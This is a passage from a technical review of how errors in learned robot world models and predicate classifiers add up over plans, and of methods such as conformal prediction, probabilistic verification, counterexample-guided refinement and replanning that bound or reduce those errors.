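A network could recognize predicates well in images and still be wrong about what its own next movements will do. The researchers tested this separately. They let the robot carry out a whole generated sequence without new observations, then compared each prediction with the simulator's true predicates. One measure is the share of predictions that are right after rounding to true or false. Another is the average squared error at *h* steps ahead:

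error(*h*) = average of (predicted value − true value)²

Agreement was nearly perfect at every point in the sequence, and the errors were well below those of two simple baselines, one that always predicts 0.5 and one that uses how often each predicate is true in the data.

Both reference methods ignore the current image, so they are easy to beat. A stronger one would assume that every predicate keeps its current value. If each predicate changes once in 319 steps, this assumption is right about 97.5% of the time at eight steps ahead, without using any information about the movements. A more informative test would include only steps near a change, such as when the barrier opens. The published comparison also leaves out the networks with separate outputs, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from joint training.

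### What an independent check would add

Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and find limited evidence for safety where learned policies choose the movements. LIMP's guarantee is formal but covers only the step from formula to plan. The evidence that PACTS predicts its effects correctly is empirical and comes from simulated tasks like those in the training data.

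On the robot, the same network chooses the movements and predicts whether they will work. Suppose the key slips out of the gripper and the fingers close on nothing. Like UniPred's classifier for "hand empty", a network trained without failed grasps may classify the hand as full. It then generates the movements for carrying the key and predicts that `holding-key` stays true. The two outputs agree because both depend on the same mistake, and joint training does not prevent this. Quartey makes a similar point about agreement between components, writing that predicted predicates are not independent measurements of success.

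A sensor that measures how far the gripper is open could detect the missing key, and a contact switch could show whether the bolt has moved. A separate classifier would also help, even if it were no more accurate than PACTS, as long as its errors had different causes, for example because it used another camera and training data that included failures. In the PushBarrier tests, the simulator's internal state provided this check, but a robot in a house has no such reference.

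Suppose, as an invented example, that `unlock-door` fails in 5% of runs and the network wrongly predicts success in 40% of those failures. Then 2% of all runs continue with an undetected failure. Adding a sensor that misses 10% of failures as a second check reduces this to 0.2% if the two checks err independently, or to 0.5% if the network also wrongly predicts success in every failure that the sensor misses. The sensor will also raise some false alarms, which waste time because the robot repeats a skill that had worked.

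Measuring these rates takes many trials, since 1,000 runs would contain only about 50 failures. A sensor also checks only the condition it was installed to detect.

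## How small errors in a learned model affect whole plans

A model can be right about almost every step and still produce plans that mostly fail, because errors add up over a long plan. Plans also take the robot into states that the training data hardly covered, and a search for good plans tends to find the ones the model is wrong about.

### Errors add up over a plan

Suppose a model mispredicts each step with a probability of at most 1%. Write *E*ᵢ for the event that it mispredicts step *i* of a 20-step plan. By the union bound,

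*P*(*E*₁ or … or *E*₂₀) ≤ *P*(*E*₁) + … + *P*(*E*₂₀) ≤ 20 × 0.01 = 0.20

If a learned model mispredicts each step with probability at most 1%, it makes an error somewhere in a 20-step plan with probability at most 20%, however the errors depend on one another. If the errors are independent and each has a probability of exactly 1%, the model gets all 20 steps right with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so it mispredicts about 18% of plans. If the errors always occur together, perhaps because one bad camera angle spoils every reading in a run, it mispredicts 1% of plans. To keep the bound for a 20-step plan at 5%, the error per step must be at most 0.25%.

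Errors in predicted positions can also grow from step to step. Let ε be the most the model can add to the error in one step, and let *L* be the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the real system can stretch the distance between two states. The error after *t* + 1 steps is then at most

*e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *L* · *e*ₜ + ε

With ε = 1 mm, the bound after 20 steps is 20 mm for *L* = 1, 57 mm for *L* = 1.1 and 5 mm for *L* = 0.8. Skills that use feedback to draw the robot towards a target have a small *L*, so earlier errors shrink as the plan runs.

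An error may also stay hidden for a while. Kim and colleagues point out that a robot can misidentify an object early in a task and seem to do well until a later step requires it to touch that object.

### Plans lead to unfamiliar states

Developers measure an error rate such as 1% on recorded data. Applying that rate to a 20-step plan assumes that the plan visits states and uses actions like those in the recordings.

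Suppose the data contain 1,000 passes through doorways, 990 slow and 10 fast. The model predicts every slow pass correctly, but it predicts that fast passes succeed when the robot actually hits the frame every time. The model's average error is only 1%, but a planner that minimizes travel time will choose the fast pass at every doorway, so the model's prediction will be wrong at every doorway in the plan.

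The general relation is

error on the plan ≤ *C* × average error on the data

where *C* is the largest factor by which the plan uses any combination of state and action more often than the data do. Here fast passes go from 1% of the data to 100% of the plan, so *C* = 100 and the bound is 100%. If the plan uses a combination that never occurs in the data, *C* is infinite.

A worst-case bound would have to limit the error at every state and action the plan might use, even those rare or absent in the data. Such a bound requires more than data. It also needs an assumption, such as the Lipschitz constants used by the interval models, or a planner restricted to states the data covers well. Samari and colleagues note that the mismatch between a model learned from data and the true system remains difficult to quantify.

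### Search favors the model's mistakes

Now suppose a planner considers 10,000 candidate plans, of which 1% work. The model accepts 95% of the plans that work and wrongly accepts 2% of the rest:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 plans that work | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 plans that fail | 198 | 9,702 |

Of the 293 accepted plans, 198 fail, so a planner that picks one at random will return a failing plan about 68% of the time, even though the model classifies 98% of all candidates correctly. If half of the candidates worked, only about 2% of accepted plans would fail. For 95% of accepted plans to work when only 1% of candidates do, the model could accept only about 0.05% of bad plans.

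Planning can make model errors more harmful because planners usually return the plan that scores best in the model instead of a random valid one. In a symbolic model, leaving out a precondition keeps every existing plan valid and can add new ones, so the shortest valid plan either stays the same length or gets shorter. If the learned operator for `unlock-door` lacks `holding-key`, the correct five-step plan is still valid in the model, but so is `go-to-door`, `unlock-door`, `open-door`. A planner that prefers short plans returns the three-step plan, which always fails.

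Decision theorists call a related effect the *optimizer's curse*: the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate. Suppose each plan *i* has a true value μᵢ and an estimate *V*ᵢ that is right on average. Let *b* be the plan that is truly best and *c* the plan with the highest estimate. Then *V*_c ≥ *V*_b, and therefore

E[*V*_c] ≥ E[*V*_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c]

If all plans succeed 70% of the time and the model's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest of 10 estimates will average about 78%, and the highest of 1,000 about 86%. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate does no harm here, because the plans are equally good. It does harm when the estimates are less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose the model correctly estimates that one familiar plan succeeds 80% of the time. The planner also considers 100 unfamiliar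 plans that succeed 50% of the time, and the estimates for these have a standard deviation of 15 points. About nine times in ten, at least one unfamiliar plan will have an estimate above 80%, and the planner will choose a plan that succeeds only half the time.

### Planners that search too long

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in planners that search for motor commands in a learned latent model. One of them, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, samples new sequences around those and repeats. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round. In a task called Wall, where an agent has to get through a door into another room, they found:

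| Rounds of search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

Over the first 30 rounds of search, the predicted outcome kept improving. After 10 rounds, on average 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real. After 20 rounds only 44% was, so the model's errors mainly determined which plan the search chose. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

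Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to faulty training data. The stored positions changed by only half as much as the agent moved in the images. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, but the planner found oversized actions that the model predicted would end at the goal. After further training on corrected positions, the share of solved problems rose from 39% to 82%.

Keeping the search close to familiar actions helps to some extent. *Back on Track* (2026) corrects a robot's policy during use by sampling candidates around the action the policy would have taken. It reports that this reduces exploitation of the model's errors but doesn't eliminate it, and the candidates must still vary enough to include a useful correction. Limiting each action to the range in the data doesn't prevent every failure either. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, Tian and colleagues found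 that this limit left the share of lost problems at 16%, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Their own remedy is to check each plan against its predicted states. A small network estimates the total movement command between two successive predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. But success fell in five of the six combinations that had lost few problems, so a designer should first measure whether a planner needs the check.

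### Requiring a margin

A planner can also require that a plan succeed by some margin. Suppose this stricter test accepts only 80 of the 100 working plans in the example above, and only 10 of the 9,900 bad ones. The failure rate among accepted plans drops from 68% to 11%, but the planner rejects more working plans.

This works only if bad plans tend to score worse than good ones, and in Tian and colleagues' experiments they hardly did. Given one failing and one working plan, choosing the one with the worse predicted outcome would have identified the failing plan about 51% of the time on Wall and 55% with the cube, where guessing gives 50%. No threshold on such a score separates failing plans from working ones. A margin based on the model's measured errors is more promising, provided they were measured in the conditions where the robot will use the plan.

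### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing such a margin from data, with no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the basic rule. Collect *N* errors, sort them, and take as the bound the error with rank

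*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error then stays within the bound with a probability of at least 1 − α. The proof needs only that the old errors and the new one be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the *N* + 1.

With 199 trial stops at the door and α = 5%, the bound is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 4 cm, a planner can require that `unlock-door` work from every point within 4 cm of the predicted stopping point.

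For a plan with 20 steps, a designer could apply the union bound and set α to 0.25% at each step. With 199 runs, the rule would then need the 200th smallest of only 199 errors, so it gives no finite bound. A finite bound requires at least 399 runs, and with exactly 399 it is the largest error among them. Geng and colleagues warn that such bounds become too loose to be practical as plans get longer. It is better to record one number per run, such as the largest error over all 20 steps. With 199 runs, the 190th smallest of these numbers covers all 20 steps of a new run with 95% probability.

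One method lets the error bound vary with the state, because a camera's images may blur at high speed and a laser scanner may misread reflections from certain directions. It combines these bounds with known equations of motion to compute the region containing every position the system could reach. For a simulated car in a valley and a small racing car, these regions were significantly smaller than those computed with bounds that vary only over time.

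The same rule works for predicates. The error for a labeled photograph is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. Suppose the bound is 0.7. If the classifier gives `holding-key` a probability of 0.9, "false" would have an error of 0.9, which is above the bound, so only "true" remains. At a probability of 0.6, both answers remain and the robot should treat the predicate as unknown. A bound that covers a whole symbolic state should be calculated from each photograph's largest error over all predicates.

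Exchangeability fails if the light changes after calibration. It can also fail because of the search. If the developers calibrate on randomly chosen plans and the planner then returns the most promising of 10,000, that plan's error no longer comes from the same distribution. One solution is to calibrate on whole problems, as *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) does. Its problems differ in obstacles, starting points and goals, and its guarantee covers a new problem from the same distribution. *CoFineLLM* (2025) similarly calibrates a language model's choices over whole missions.

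Like SkillWrapper's bound, the guarantee holds only on average over new cases. Separate bounds for different situations help with this, but they don't necessarily make the robot better at its task. In *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026), a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole. The calibrated versions did better than the uncalibrated one, but good coverage in every type of contact did not always improve performance further.

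### Planning with uncertain predicates

A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are true. A planner can use such probabilities instead of rounding them to true or false.

Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, ask a vision-language model about each predicate and record the probabilities of the answers "true" and "false". If "not enough evidence" is the most likely answer, the image leaves the robot's belief unchanged. Their program then collects the most likely symbolic states until their total probability reaches a threshold θ, and a planner searches for one plan that works from all of them. For example, when a bowl may be inside a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is there.

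They prove that the true state is among those collected if

∑ |*p*(predicate) − true value| < θ

where the true value is 1 or 0 and the sum runs over all predicates. With 12 predicates, each with a probability of 0.95 for the correct answer, the sum is 0.6 and a threshold of 0.9 is enough. With 20 such predicates the sum is 1, and the theorem no longer applies at any threshold. A single predicate with a probability of 0.95 for the *wrong* answer is also enough to break the condition at θ = 0.9.

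In simulated household tasks with GPT-4.1, the method did much better than a planner that used plain true-or-false answers:

| Difficulty | Success, true or false | Success, probabilities | First plan valid, true or false | First plan valid, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40.0% | 86.7% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Medium | 21.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Hard | 0.0% | 66.7% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

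The percentages are rough, because they could come from as few as 15, 14 and 9 trials. On the medium and hard tasks, the first plans were valid equally often, which suggests that the advantage came from what the robot did after it started acting. The program combines the probabilities from successive images as if each image were independent evidence. If the robot sees the same misleading view twice and the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 each time, the combined probability of that answer rises to 0.988.

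An agent can also look again before acting. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, Wu and Yu (2025) let a simulated robot move its camera closer or push an obstacle aside when its confidence is low. The robot succeeded in 94%, 90% and 88% of trials on three block-stacking goals, with 50 trials per goal. Its predicate classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score of 0.68 on a scale where 1 means no missed and no false detections. The paper's theoretical bound on how quickly the planner reaches a decision depends on good calibration.

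### Verification with a model of perception errors

A verifier can include a robot's perception errors in the system it checks. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, did this for a simulated car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and used 181,000 images to estimate the probability of detection in each bin. They widened each estimate into an interval, first to allow for limited data and then for changes in the probability within the bin. A model checker then combined these intervals with the car's equations of motion.

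To find the true risk, Cleaveland and colleagues ran the car 500 times from 50 m away at 20 m/s, and it crashed 330 times. For every bin width they tried, their model's range for the probability of safety contained the range consistent with these runs. The result from a simpler model, which used the estimated probabilities without intervals, never contained the true value. The guarantee depends on the second widening being large enough. They calculate its size from a fitted curve and state that they assume the curve is adequate. With wide bins, the range can also be too broad to be very useful.

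Error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore uses a separate table of errors for each environmental condition. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test whether an existing model still applies in a new setting by collecting data there and calculating the probability that the new error rates lie within the model's original intervals.

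They tried this with a simulated agent that moves towards a target it sees imprecisely. In four datasets from the original setting, the agent always succeeded and the calculated confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. They then shifted the agent's estimates of the target in one direction. For ten large shifts, its success rate fell to between 3% and 50%, and the confidence was zero each time. They left out smaller shifts, for which they couldn't tell whether the old model still applied, so the test's ability to detect subtle changes is unknown. The reported confidence is the median over all cells of the model, so up to half of the cells could fit worse. Their theorem covers only a stricter version that uses the worst cell.

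### Refining the model from counterexamples

A check can fail because the system is unsafe or because the abstraction is too coarse. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a technique from software verification, separates the two cases:

1. Check the safety property in a coarse over-approximation. If it holds there, it holds for the real system, and the procedure stops.
2. Otherwise, take the counterexample, a path in the model that violates the property, and test whether the real system can follow it.
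3. If it can, the danger is real. If it can't, split the abstract state that made the false path possible and return to step 1.

In the floor model, for example, the check rejects a safe route along the eastern side of the cell next to the stairs, because in the model the agent can drift onto the stairs from anywhere in that cell. Splitting the cell in two removes the false alarm.

*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) combines this idea with learning. A learner proposes a relation between the finite model and the real system, and a verifier searches for a point that violates it. The program adds any such point to the training data. If the learner can't find a suitable relation, the program divides some cells further. When the verifier finds no more violations, the relation is proven.

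The proof requires a verifier that can rule out violations everywhere, including at unsampled points. For a learned symbolic model, the counterexamples usually come from failed runs. If `unlock-door` fails because the robot holds the key by the wrong end, the program can split `holding-key` into two predicates, much as SkillWrapper does when two recorded runs conflict. But a lack of failures in recent runs doesn't rule out failures in untested situations, and the robot would have to fall to learn about the stairs this way.

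Retraining a neural model on the states its planner reaches works similarly. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes planners that choose actions regardless of whether those actions resemble the training data. Its method repeatedly adds corrected versions of the planner's trajectories to that data. The repetition is necessary because the planner may find new errors in each retrained model.

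### Replanning after each step

If the robot observes the result of every step and plans again, a wrong prediction may only delay it. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, but the robot notices and can correct nine out of ten of these errors. Then only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of failure over 20 steps falls from 18% to about 2%.

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, replanning raised success on the cube task from 64% to 70%, and their consistency check raised it further to 81%. On Wall, success reached 88% with replanning, but the standard procedure for that task also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse.

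Replanning too readily can also cause trouble when perception is unreliable. A vision-language model's answer may change from one image to the next, so Azran and colleagues don't replan at every mismatch. Their robot makes a new plan when the current one has become improbable, when the next action might be unsafe, or when the plan has ended without success. It needed about two plans per task, compared with 4 to 10 for the method that uses true-or-false answers.

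A new plan from the same flawed model can repeat the old mistake. The robot with true-or-false answers had no evidence that the bowl was in the cabinet, so it kept planning to drive to a bowl it couldn't see. Replanning also comes too late for a step that the robot can't undo.
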